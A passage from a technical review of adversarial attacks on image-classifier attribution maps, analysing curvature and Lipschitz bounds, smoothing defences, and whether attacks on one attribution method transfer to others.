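$$v^\top D_u \nu = \frac{v^\top H u}{\|\nabla f\|}$$

Only the part of the Hessian that acts within the surface matters here. For a given Hessian, the surface curves more where the gradient is smaller.

The level surfaces of the model $g(w^\top x)$ have zero curvature however large $g''$ is, so an attack can only rescale the gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses this one-layer model to derive stability bounds. The bound for the saliency map depends on the largest value of $|g''|$ and on $\|w\|$, and the one for Integrated Gradients also depends on the distance to the baseline. But the saliency map of this model always lies along $w$, so the first bound limits how much the map's strength can change, not which pixels matter. If $g$ is strictly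 increasing, an attacker who keeps the score constant cannot change the saliency map at all. A useful account of attribution attacks therefore needs a model with at least two layers.

### The curvature theorem

The main theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues limits how far the normal can turn between two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same level surface. It assumes that

- every non-linearity in the network is a softplus with parameter $\beta$;
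- the part of $S$ within some distance of $p$ is connected, and contains $p_0$;
- the gradient has length at least $c > 0$ everywhere on that part.

Then

$$\|\nu(p) - \nu(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_S(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature of largest size on that part of the surface. The geodesic distance $d_S$ is the length of the shortest route between the points that stays on it. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on $c$.

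The proof starts by differentiating the network twice. This produces one term per layer, and each term contains the second derivative of softplus, which is at most proportional to $\beta$. With $K$ layers and weight matrices $W_l$, the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta\tilde C$, where

$$\tilde C = \sum_{m=1}^{K} \Big( \prod_{l \le m} \|W_l\|_F^2 \prod_{l > m} \|W_l\|_F \Big)$$

Dividing this by the length of the gradient gives a limit on the curvature, $|\lambda_{\max}| \le \beta \tilde C / c$. The last step adds up how much the normal turns along the shortest route.

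Because $\nu$ has length one, the left side of the theorem determines the cosine distance, which equals $\tfrac12\|\nu(p)-\nu(p_0)\|^2$. If an attack on a softplus network reaches a cosine distance of 1 along a route of length $s$, then $\|\nu(p)-\nu(p_0)\|=\sqrt2$, and the curvature somewhere on the route must be at least $\sqrt2/s$.

This curvature can be fairly gentle, because an invisible change that is small in every pixel can still move the image a long way in total. Suppose an attack changes each of 150,000 values by 8 levels out of 255. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, each value changes by only about 0.03, but the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 12. Moving that far along the surface of a sphere with a radius just under 8 turns the normal by a right angle.

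Dombrowski and colleagues draw two conclusions from the theorem. First, the path between two images along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between them, so images that look the same can have very different maps. Second, a smaller $\beta$ lowers the limit on the curvature, so they argue for softplus smoothing as a defence.

However, the theorem gives only an upper bound on how far the gradient can turn. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable direction, but an attack can still fail where curvature is high. The theorem also applies to the softplus copy on which the attacker searches, not to the ReLU network that produces the final map. As $\beta$ grows and the copy approaches the original, the bound goes to infinity.

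### Six methods attacked one at a time

Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks on each of six methods, using random pairs of ImageNet photographs and VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers. The supplement lists 500 steps of gradient descent for Integrated Gradients and 1,500 for each of the other methods.

They usually raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, which worked slightly better than keeping it fixed. They kept it fixed for LRP, because LRP's rules do not contain the second derivative of ReLU and raising $\beta$ did not make the search faster. They also got comparable results for saliency maps on three other image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and for LRP on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs.

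All six methods were vulnerable, but the experiment did not measure transfer. Each perturbation attacked one method directly, using a target computed by that same method. If two methods are highly sensitive in different directions, a direct attack can succeed on each without transferring to the other.

### Dropping the condition of constant output

Real attacks change the output slightly, so the altered image is not exactly on $S$. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removed this condition. For any path $\gamma$ from the original input to the altered one, the change in the gradient is the Hessian added up along the path:

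$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt$$

If the Hessian's norm never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path. The straight line is the shortest path, so the change is at most $H^*\|\delta\|$. This bound is simpler than the curvature theorem and makes no assumption about the output, but it includes changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction.

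They then trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of smoothing. For each network they recorded the Hessian norm and the correlation between saliency maps before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the input range. The five networks below all classified about 86 percent of test images correctly.

| Network | Hessian norm | Weight norm | Correlation of maps after noise |
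|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 503.6 | 30.0 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 280.7 | 28.7 | 0.39 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 59.2 | 27.8 | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 10, strong weight decay | 9.5 | 4.8 | 0.64 |
| Softplus, β = 10, training penalty on the Hessian | 8.5 | 20.6 | 0.84 |

In the first three rows, a smaller Hessian goes with a more stable map, as the theory predicts. The last two rows are harder to explain by the Hessian alone. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, cut the Hessian norm to 9.5, about a sixth of its value in the third row, yet the maps were hardly more stable. The network in the last row had almost the same Hessian norm as the weight-decay network but much more stable maps.

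This may be because correlation ignores a map's overall scale, so the relevant quantity is the curvature, which is the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. Smaller weights probably shorten the gradient too, in which case the curvature falls much less than the Hessian. This is a guess, because the table does not list gradient lengths. The test also used random noise, and a direct attack could rank the networks differently.

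The theoretical limit on the Hessian is too loose to be a useful estimate of its size. If each of the six weight layers in these networks had a norm of 5, the largest term in $\tilde C$ alone would be $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, while the measured Hessian norms in the table are at most about 500. The formula still shows that smaller weights and a smaller $\beta$ both lower the limit.

$\beta$ alone does not determine how smooth a network is. Any softplus network with $\beta = 1$ can be converted to one with $\beta = 10$ by changing its weights and biases, without changing its output for any input, and therefore without changing its saliency maps. Dombrowski and colleagues checked whether training compensates for $\beta$ in this way and found that it does not, because the weight norms stay similar when $\beta$ changes. Lowering $\beta$ before training therefore does give a smoother function.

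### Kinks again

For ReLU networks, the 2020 paper replaces the missing second derivative with a spike at each kink. Its example is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)$$

For $c > 0$, the level line $f = c$ consists of three straight pieces joined at two corners. The gradients on the two outer pieces are perpendicular to each other. The corners are $\sqrt2\,c$ apart, so at an output of 0.01, a step slightly longer than 0.014 can turn the saliency map by a right angle without changing the output.

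The same paper proves a general limit for fully connected ReLU networks. If the output is constant along the path and the path crosses $k$ kinks, then

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+\delta)\|^2 \le k \prod_{l} \|W_l\|_F^2$$

The gradient's norm is at most $\prod_l \|W_l\|_F$, so two gradients can differ by at most twice this product. The theorem's bound reaches that value at $k = 4$ kinks. A perturbation of a photograph usually crosses far more than four kinks in a deep network, and the theorem's bound is then no tighter than this simpler one.

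### Two different Lipschitz constants

Wang and colleagues define robustness without reference to surfaces. Let $m(x)$ be an attribution map. It is locally robust with constant $\rho$ if, for every $x'$ within a distance $r$ of $x$,

$$\|m(x) - m(x')\| \le \rho\,\|x - x'\|$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, which means the map may change by at most $\rho$ for each unit of distance. Sarpong and Commey list such a condition among the axioms for attribution methods, but add that saliency maps do not satisfy it in practice.

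The first theorem of Wang and colleagues says that the model's own Lipschitz constant controls $\rho$ for the saliency map. If the class score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance near $x$, then $\rho$ is supposed to be at most proportional to $L$. In the proof, $x^*$ is the nearby point at which the gradient has changed most relative to its distance from $x$. Neither gradient is longer than $L$, so they differ by at most $2L$, and

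$$\rho \le \frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|}$$

The proof ends here with the conclusion that $\rho$ is proportional to $L$. But the denominator varies and can be arbitrarily small, so the right side can grow without limit.

This happens at every kink. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ has $L = 1$, and its gradient is 0 at $z = -h$ and 1 at $z = h$. The change per unit of distance is $1/(2h)$, which is 50 for $h = 0.01$ and 5,000 for $h = 0.0001$. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ also has $L = 1$, although its gradient can turn by a right angle over an arbitrarily short distance. The gradient's own Lipschitz constant, $L_g$, is what limits such changes, and $L$ says very little about it:

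| Function of one variable | Lipschitz constant of the function, L | Lipschitz constant of its gradient, L_g |
|---|---|---|
| 100z | 100 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1 | 25 |
| ReLU | 1 | infinite |

The steep linear function has the largest $L$ in the table, but its gradient is constant, so no change to the input can alter it. The theorem establishes only that two nearby gradients differ by at most $2L$. Two gradients of length $L$ that point in opposite directions satisfy this bound, so it does not restrict the direction of a saliency map.

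Later work relies on the second derivative instead. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) credits Dombrowski and colleagues and Wang and colleagues with showing that a bound on the Hessian affects robustness. Myana and colleagues assume separately that $L$ and $L_g$ are finite. They note that the assumption about $L_g$ holds for networks with smooth non-linearities, which are now the norm, and that in a ReLU network such as ResNet-101 it fails only at the kinks. However, attacks exploit those kinks, and a finite $L_g$ can still be very large. Both constants are too hard to compute for deep networks, so a user cannot use either to check whether a particular map is safe.

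Wang and colleagues also have a result about the Hessian. For a perturbation of length at most $r$, they estimate the largest change in the saliency map as

$$r \cdot \max_i |\xi_i|$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at $x$. They use it to motivate Smooth Surface Regularization, a training penalty on the largest eigenvalue. This is a first-order estimate, and it uses the Hessian at the original image only. For the raw score of a ReLU network, that Hessian is zero at almost every image, so the estimate predicts no change even where an attack would succeed. The bound by Dombrowski and colleagues avoids this error for smooth networks because it takes the largest Hessian anywhere, including along the way to the altered image.

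### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred model

Wang and colleagues are on firmer ground with SmoothGrad, because they can work with the blurred model whose gradient it is:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

The equality holds because the order of averaging and differentiating can be swapped. Dombrowski and colleagues had similarly shown that averaging the gradient of a single ReLU over noise from a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus. If the weight vector has length one, the noise has a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$, so $\beta = 10$ corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.17$.

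The Hessian of the blurred model is

$$H_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta\eta^\top - \sigma^2 I)\, f(x+\eta)\big]$$

If $|f|$ never exceeds $F$, each of the two terms in the brackets contributes at most $F/\sigma^2$. SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $2F/\sigma^2$, which is Wang and colleagues' second theorem. This bound applies to softmax probabilities, where $F = 1$, but usually not to raw class scores, which can grow without limit.

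A different bound, from *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011), a paper on optimising functions with kinks, covers raw scores. Between two inputs, a blurred gradient changes by at most $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the original function, times the difference between the noise distributions centred on them. For Gaussian noise, this gives the blurred gradient a Lipschitz constant of about $0.8\,L/\sigma$. Agarwal and colleagues prove the same dependence on $1/\sigma$ and extend it to C-LIME through its equivalence with SmoothGrad. The model's Lipschitz constant therefore limits how fast SmoothGrad can change with the input, although it does not limit how fast the saliency map can change.

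For photographs, even this guarantee is weak. SmoothGrad maps can never differ by more than $2L$, so the bound $0.8\,L\|\delta\|/\sigma$ is informative only when $\|\delta\|$ is less than $2.5\,\sigma$, which is 0.5 for $\sigma = 0.2$. Spread evenly over 150,000 values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about a third of one brightness level, while the attacks in the literature allow several levels. SmoothGrad may well be harder to attack at those sizes, but the theorems do not prove it.

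The guarantees also describe the exact average over the noise, but in practice SmoothGrad averages perhaps 50 gradients. If the noise draws stay fixed, the map for a ReLU network still jumps whenever one of the noisy copies of the input crosses a kink. With 50 copies, each jump is a fiftieth of the full jump in the gradient, but a jump of any size makes the Lipschitz constant infinite again.

By a further proposition, if $\sigma > \sqrt{rF/L}$, then the upper bound on SmoothGrad's constant is smaller than the upper bound on the saliency map's. Wang and colleagues describe this as a condition under which SmoothGrad is more robust, but a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller actual value. For example, take the function that equals 0 for $z < 0$, $z$ for $0 \le z \le 1$, and 1 for $z > 1$, at the input $z = 0.1$, with $r = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. Here $L = F = 1$, so the condition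 holds because $\sigma$ is greater than $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$.

| Method | Upper bound on the constant | Actual constant |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | at least 40 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 32 | about 1.5 |

No perturbation of size 0.05 reaches the kink at zero, so the saliency map cannot change. SmoothGrad does change, because some of its noisy copies lie across the kink. Closer to the kink, SmoothGrad is the more robust of the two, and the saliency map's constant becomes infinite. Which method is more robust therefore depends on the image. On ImageNet, the direct attacks by Wang and colleagues disturbed SmoothGrad least of the three methods, which is better evidence for SmoothGrad than the proposition is.

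### Methods that the curvature theorem does not cover

The curvature theorem applies only to the saliency map. It does not cover Integrated Gradients, even though that method also uses gradients, because the path from the baseline passes through many level surfaces. When the attacker moves the image along $S$, the intermediate points on the path also move, and they may leave their own level surfaces. SmoothGrad has a similar problem, because an attacker who holds $f$ constant may still change $f_\sigma$.

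For LRP and guided backpropagation, the support is experimental. Dombrowski and colleagues left a theory of these methods to future work, though they thought their experiments strongly suggested similar results. In their 2020 noise test, they compared an ordinary ReLU network with one that combined softplus, weight decay and a penalty on the Hessian. From the first network to the second, the correlation between maps before and after noise rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the saliency map, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP.

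Lower curvature may not be the cause of the improvement for LRP, although the improvement fits the idea that smoother networks have more stable maps of every kind. LRP uses the neurons' activations, which change continuously even at a kink, so their first derivatives matter more directly than the Hessian. Training that shrinks the weights also shrinks those derivatives, so it could stabilise LRP even without smoother gradients.

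The direct attacks of 2019 could make LRP's map for one photograph resemble its map for another, so a correlation of 0.91 under noise does not mean that LRP is safe. LRP was also the least stable of five methods in the ImageNet test by Kamath and colleagues, so its resistance to noise seems to depend heavily on the network, the LRP rule or the measure.

For all three methods that average gradients, a small $L_g$ limits how much a perturbation can change the average. If $L_g$ holds everywhere the methods evaluate the gradient, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the saliency map and SmoothGrad by at most $L_g\|\delta\|$, and the average gradient inside Integrated Gradients by at most half that. These limits hold whichever method the attacker targeted, so they also cap the absolute size of a transferred change.

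But these bounds limit direct attacks in the same way, so a smoother model could reduce the maximum effect of a direct attack as much as it reduces transfer. For instance, if the Hessian is the same everywhere, halving it halves both, and the share that transfers stays the same. Wang and colleagues say their analysis suggests that attacks are less likely to transfer when the model's surface is smooth. None of their theorems considers a perturbation optimised against one method and measured on another, so the evidence for that claim has to come from experiments.

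## Does a smoother gradient reduce transfer?

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that an attack on one attribution method is less likely to affect another if the model's decision surface is smooth. Their argument is informal. An attacker may find an image close to the original where the surface is shaped so differently that even SmoothGrad, at its chosen noise level, gives the two images different maps. Integrated Gradients has a similar weakness when two almost identical images lie on opposite sides of a ridge. A smooth surface has no sharp ridges, so a perturbation should have fewer ways to disturb several methods at once.

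This explains how an attack on the saliency map could transfer, but not why smoothing should weaken transfer more than it weakens the attack itself.

### The attack on ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues attacked only the saliency map, using 200 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 with standard training, for 50 steps per image. They compared each photograph's maps before and after the attack for the saliency map, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient. Uniform Gradient, their own variant of SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over points drawn uniformly from a neighbourhood of radius $r$, whereas SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise. The radius was 20 percent of the image's range of pixel values, the same as SmoothGrad's $\sigma$. Integrated Gradients used an all-zero baseline.

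They ran the attack with $\epsilon$ = 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table converts the areas under the curve that Wang and colleagues give for the top-k attack into averages:

| Map | Cosine distance | Share of score still on the original top 1,000 pixels | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (source) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
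| Uniform Gradient | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Integrated Gradients changed more than the two smoothed methods by every measure. Its centre of mass moved about three times as far as Uniform Gradient's. The mass-center attack and a version of Dombrowski and colleagues' targeted attack produced cosine distances for the three receiving methods within about 0.01 of those in the table. For the targeted attack, Wang and colleagues measured only how far each map moved from the original, so their results do not show whether the Integrated Gradients map came to resemble the attacker's target.

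They conclude that models with smoothed geometry run a lower risk from transferred attacks.

### The shared input factor

The attack code multiplies Uniform Gradient by the input, just as it does SmoothGrad and the saliency map (which is therefore gradient × input). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline already contains the same factor. All four maps therefore have the form $x \odot \bar g(x)$, where $\bar g$ is the gradient or an average of gradients, and the attack changes each of them by

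$$\delta \odot \bar g(x+\delta) \;+\; x \odot \big(\bar g(x+\delta) - \bar g(x)\big)$$

The first term would remain even if the gradient never changed. It is the same for all the methods wherever their gradients agree, so some of the measured transfer does not come from changes in the gradient. This part is not always small, because with $\epsilon = 16$ a pixel of brightness 64 can change by a quarter.

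All four maps share the factor, so it cannot explain why Integrated Gradients changed more than SmoothGrad. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to Integrated Gradients' lack of smoothing, but it may instead have changed most because it was the most similar to the map under attack. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline would be the same map in a ReLU network without biases, and they differ in ResNet-50 because it has biases. Repeating the test with a different baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

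The order of the two smoothed methods also fits the hypothesis poorly, because Uniform Gradient smoothed less than SmoothGrad and yet its maps changed less. Uniform noise of radius $r$ has a standard deviation of at most $r/\sqrt3$ per pixel, which here is about 12 percent of the pixel range, compared with 20 percent for SmoothGrad. Sampling error could explain this order. If the code drew new noise for every map, two SmoothGrad maps of the same unaltered image would already differ, probably by more when the noise is wider.

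### Comparing transferred with direct attacks

Direct attacks on the same network at the same four values of $\epsilon$ provide a ceiling for each receiving method. The next table uses the top-k attack and cosine distance, with ratios calculated from the unrounded areas.

| Receiving method | Transferred attack | Direct attack | Transferred ÷ direct | Transferred ÷ change in the saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
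| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

An attack that never used SmoothGrad changed the SmoothGrad map almost exactly as much as an attack designed for it. The same holds for Uniform Gradient, and for Integrated Gradients the transferred attack did slightly better than the direct one. Relative to the ceiling, transfer was practically complete for all three methods. The smoothed maps changed less because they are harder for any attack to change, and there is no sign in the numbers that this attack transferred to them less well.

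One weakness of the comparison is that the paper reports 1,000 images for the direct attacks but 200 for the transfer test. However, the saliency map's own results under the top-k attack are identical to the last digit in both, so they may come from the same images. A more serious weakness is that the comparison has no random-noise baseline. If random noise of the same size changes a SmoothGrad map by nearly 0.16, then neither attack achieved much, and their agreement would show only that both disturbed the image. It is also a little suspicious that three quite different attack objectives caused almost the same change.

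A recent benchmark gives an idea of how the methods react to noise alone. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) added uniform random noise of up to 0.2 per input value to each of 200 images, 50 times over, and recomputed the map each time. Maximum sensitivity is the largest resulting change relative to the size of the original map, averaged over the images:

| Network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
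|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.60 |

Integrated Gradients is nearly as sensitive as the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad is about half as sensitive. The methods rank in the same order on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, although its activation function has no kinks.

No attacker chose the noise, so these figures measure sensitivity rather than transfer. But the methods fall in the same order that Wang and colleagues found. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients changed 0.83 times as much as the gradient and SmoothGrad 0.51 times as much, compared with 0.86 and 0.52 under the transferred attack. The close match is partly coincidence, since the two papers measure change differently and the benchmark's gradient map is not multiplied by the input. Still, the order of the methods alone cannot show that anything specific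 to the attack carried over.

### Smoothing the explanation or smoothing the model

Wang and colleagues draw a conclusion about smooth models, but they used a single model with standard training and varied only the attribution method. In the SmoothGrad test, the blurred model $f_\sigma$ is smooth, but the attacker searched on the original, rough model. The test therefore shows how well an attack on the rough model's gradient carries over to the blurred model's gradient, whereas the hypothesis concerns two attribution methods on the *same* smooth model.

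Transfer can be measured as the absolute change in the receiving method's map, $\|\Delta B\|$, or as that change relative to the change in the source method's map, $\|\Delta B\|/\|\Delta A\|$. Smoothing a model can lower one and raise the other, so whether it reduces transfer can depend on the measure.

Suppose a model has already been blurred with Gaussian noise of width $s$. Its saliency map then uses width $s$, while SmoothGrad with noise $\sigma$ is equivalent to blurring the original model once with width $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, because the variances of independent noise add. When $s$ is much larger than $\sigma$, these widths are almost equal, so the two methods give nearly the same map.

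Take $\max(x_1, x_2)$ again and the move from $(1.02, 1.00)$ to $(1.00, 1.02)$. If the model has blur $s$, the move changes each entry of the saliency map by $\mathrm{erf}(0.01/s)$, where erf is the error function. For SmoothGrad, $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ replaces $s$. With $\sigma = 0.2$:

| Blur of the model, s | Change in saliency map | Change in SmoothGrad | Share that transfers | Share if both maps include the input factor |
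|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 1.000 | 0.056 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.02 | 0.520 | 0.056 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 71% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 98% | 99% |
| Linear limit | 0 | 0 | undefined | 100% |

The absolute change in SmoothGrad falls to a fifth of its value from the first row to the fourth, so the hypothesis is right in this sense, but the share that transfers rises from 6 to 98 percent. An auditor who worries about how wrong the second map could be would therefore prefer the smooth model, but would learn less from comparing the two maps to see if only one has changed, because both change together.

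In every row, the attack changes SmoothGrad as much as a direct attack would, because a direct attack with the same limit of 0.02 per feature would make the same move. Transfer on the original model is therefore complete relative to a direct attack, even though the share is only 6 percent. The results for SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 were similar, with a share of 52 percent but 98 percent of the effect of a direct attack.

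The last row follows for any linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$. The saliency map, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient all equal $w$ everywhere, so no attack can change them and the share is zero divided by zero. With the input factor included, as in the experiment, all three become $x \odot w$, and so does Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. Every perturbation then changes all four maps by exactly

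$$\delta \odot w$$

and transfer is complete whatever the attacker does. In the example, the limiting map moves from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$, a cosine distance of only 0.0002. Complete transfer of a negligible change is harmless, which is why a transfer ratio is of little use without the absolute change beside it.

The share does not have to rise with smoothness. Without the input factor, it stays the same if training only scales down the non-linear part of the model. If two methods' maps differ by at most $\eta$ at both the original and the altered image, their changes differ by at most $2\eta$. The share is then within $2\eta/\|\Delta A\|$ of 1, where $\Delta A$ is the change in the source's map. A smoother model probably reduces both $\eta$ and $\|\Delta A\|$, and the share rises if $\eta$ falls faster.

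### Evidence from smoother networks

Wang and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to cause wrong predictions. By expanding the loss to second order, they argue that such training mainly shortens the gradient but also lowers the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, so it should make the gradient somewhat smoother. Under direct top-k attacks, the average cosine distances fell sharply:

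| Method | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.14 | 0.07 |

They did not run the transfer test on this network. If the direct attacks came close to the largest possible change, a transferred attack could not have changed Integrated Gradients by much more than 0.06, compared with the 0.27 they measured on the standard network. This supports the hypothesis for the absolute change, at least for adversarial training, but leaves the share unknown. SmoothGrad's advantage over Integrated Gradients also disappeared, which is expected if the network had become smooth enough that averaging over noise added little.

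*SAM* (2020), a study of how settings affect attribution maps, has indirect evidence that methods agree more on robust networks. SmoothGrad maps were substantially more consistent across noise levels for robust versions of two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet, than for the ordinary versions. As the noise level rose, the ordinary ResNet's maps became noisier and the robust ResNet's became smoother. SmoothGrad at a very low noise level is almost a saliency map, so consistency across noise levels means that a family of methods gives similar maps, which would reduce $\eta$. But *SAM* did not attack the images, and the robust network's maps also change less under attack, so the share could rise or fall.

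A direct test would be to train one architecture to several degrees of smoothness, attack each network's saliency map, and measure the other methods against both random noise and direct attacks. Wang and colleagues had suitable CIFAR-10 networks, including some trained with their Hessian penalty, but tested them only with direct attacks.

### Attacks on predictions

Wang and colleagues say the phenomenon they demonstrate is already widely known for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's prediction. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so an attacker can build the perturbation on a surrogate model and use it on a target model whose weights are secret. Research on this kind of transfer does not support a simple rule that smoothness reduces it.

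Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that three things matter: the size of the target's input gradient, the alignment between the gradients of surrogate and target, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. The first two follow from a linear approximation. If the attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

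$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell_{\text{target}}\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The variability of the loss affects the search. On a very irregular surrogate, the attacker can get stuck at a local optimum that fails even against the same type of classifier trained on different data. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, simpler surrogates typically worked better because their loss varied less. So a smoother *source* tends to make attacks transfer more.

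An attribution attack has a similar structure, with the averaged Hessian in place of the target's gradient. For a small perturbation of length $\epsilon$, the change in the receiving method's map is the largest change that a perturbation of that length could cause, multiplied by a factor for alignment between the methods. Smoothing reduces the largest possible change, which is the effect Wang and colleagues had in mind, but it need not reduce the alignment.

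*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of classifiers that do not share weaknesses, treats smoothness and alignment together. It calls a model $\beta$-smooth if the gradient of its loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\beta$, so that $\beta = 0$ means a loss that is linear in the input. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the softplus parameter.) For a targeted attack that usually succeeds on the surrogate, the probability that it also succeeds on the target is at least

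$$C - k\sqrt{1-S}$$

where $S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients at any input. The positive numbers $C$ and $k$ depend on the models and the attack. As $\beta$ grows, $C$ falls and $k$ rises, so the guarantee of transfer becomes weaker.

Rough models have a lower guarantee of transfer because their gradients at one point are a poor guide to what happens a short distance away, but attacks don't necessarily transfer less between them. Two rough classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries lie arbitrarily close together, and an attack would then still transfer. In smooth models, similar gradients ensure transfer and perpendicular gradients prevent it. *TRS* trains its classifiers to have both smoothness and perpendicular gradients, because perpendicular gradients alone did not ensure low transfer.

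Attribution methods on a single model all use the gradient of the same function, so they can't be trained to have dissimilar gradients the way separate models can. Smoothing also brings the gradients at nearby points closer together. By the reasoning in *TRS*, an attack should carry over more easily when gradients are both smooth and aligned.

Recent experiments with adversarial training support the same conclusion. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built perturbations on four small architectures and applied them to eight larger ones, using a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 perturbed ImageNet photographs, so lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

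| Source model | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks crafted on adversarially trained models transferred better to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues think this is because robust models rely on features that many models share. In their example, the Integrated Gradients map of a robust network highlights an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard network's map highlights feather texture and background.

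However, they did not measure smoothness, and adversarial training changes much else about a model. Their attack could also change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, eight times the limit used in training, so the robust targets had little protection left against an attack suited to them. The robust targets resisted attacks from standard sources better than the standard targets did. This matches the pattern for attribution maps, where a smoother target limits the damage and a smoother source may increase it.

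The analogy with attacks on predictions fails for linear models. An attack on a prediction uses the first derivative, so a linear classifier remains vulnerable, and an attack on one carries over fully to another with a parallel gradient. An attack on a saliency map has to change the gradient, which is constant in a linear model. Smoothness can therefore protect an attribution map in a way that it cannot protect a prediction. Transfer is also measured differently, because a prediction either changes or does not, while an attribution map can change by any amount. If an attack barely changes one map and most of that change carries over to another, only some measures count it as transfer.

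The results for classifiers suggest a test that needs no new training. Attacks on SmoothGrad should transfer to the saliency map better than attacks on the saliency map transfer to SmoothGrad. An attack on SmoothGrad is an attack on a blurred copy of the model, and it may have to push the image well past a kink to have much effect. Wang and colleagues attacked SmoothGrad directly, but they reported transfer only for attacks on the saliency map.

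## When attacks do not transfer: different goals and different kinds of method

Wang and colleagues found that attacks on the saliency map disturbed Integrated Gradients almost as much. Two other groups concluded that attacks on one attribution method rarely work on another. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the groups defined transfer differently. Wang and colleagues measured how far the second method's map moved from the original, while the other two groups checked whether it matched a map the attacker had chosen. Those two groups also tested methods that have less in common than the saliency map and Integrated Gradients do.

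### Changing the label while the map stays normal

When an ordinary attack makes a classifier mislabel a photograph, the attribution map usually changes as well, and a person who checks the map may notice that something is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that avoids this. It changes the label, so it is not an attribution attack in the strict sense, but it keeps the map close to that of the unaltered photograph:

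$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(F(x+\delta),\, c\big) + \lambda\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $c$ is a randomly chosen wrong class, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the network confidently predicts $c$. The limit $\epsilon$ is about 8 brightness levels. The search works better if it starts with a few hundred steps of an ordinary attack on the label and then adds the second term.

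Zhang and colleagues attacked a gradient method that takes the absolute values of the saliency map, CAM, and two methods that pick out an important region of the image, MASK and RTS. MASK searches each image separately for a small region that, when replaced with noise, sharply lowers the probability of the predicted class. RTS is a neural network trained in advance to predict such a region in a single pass. It reads the image through an encoder, a ResNet that outputs its own feature maps.

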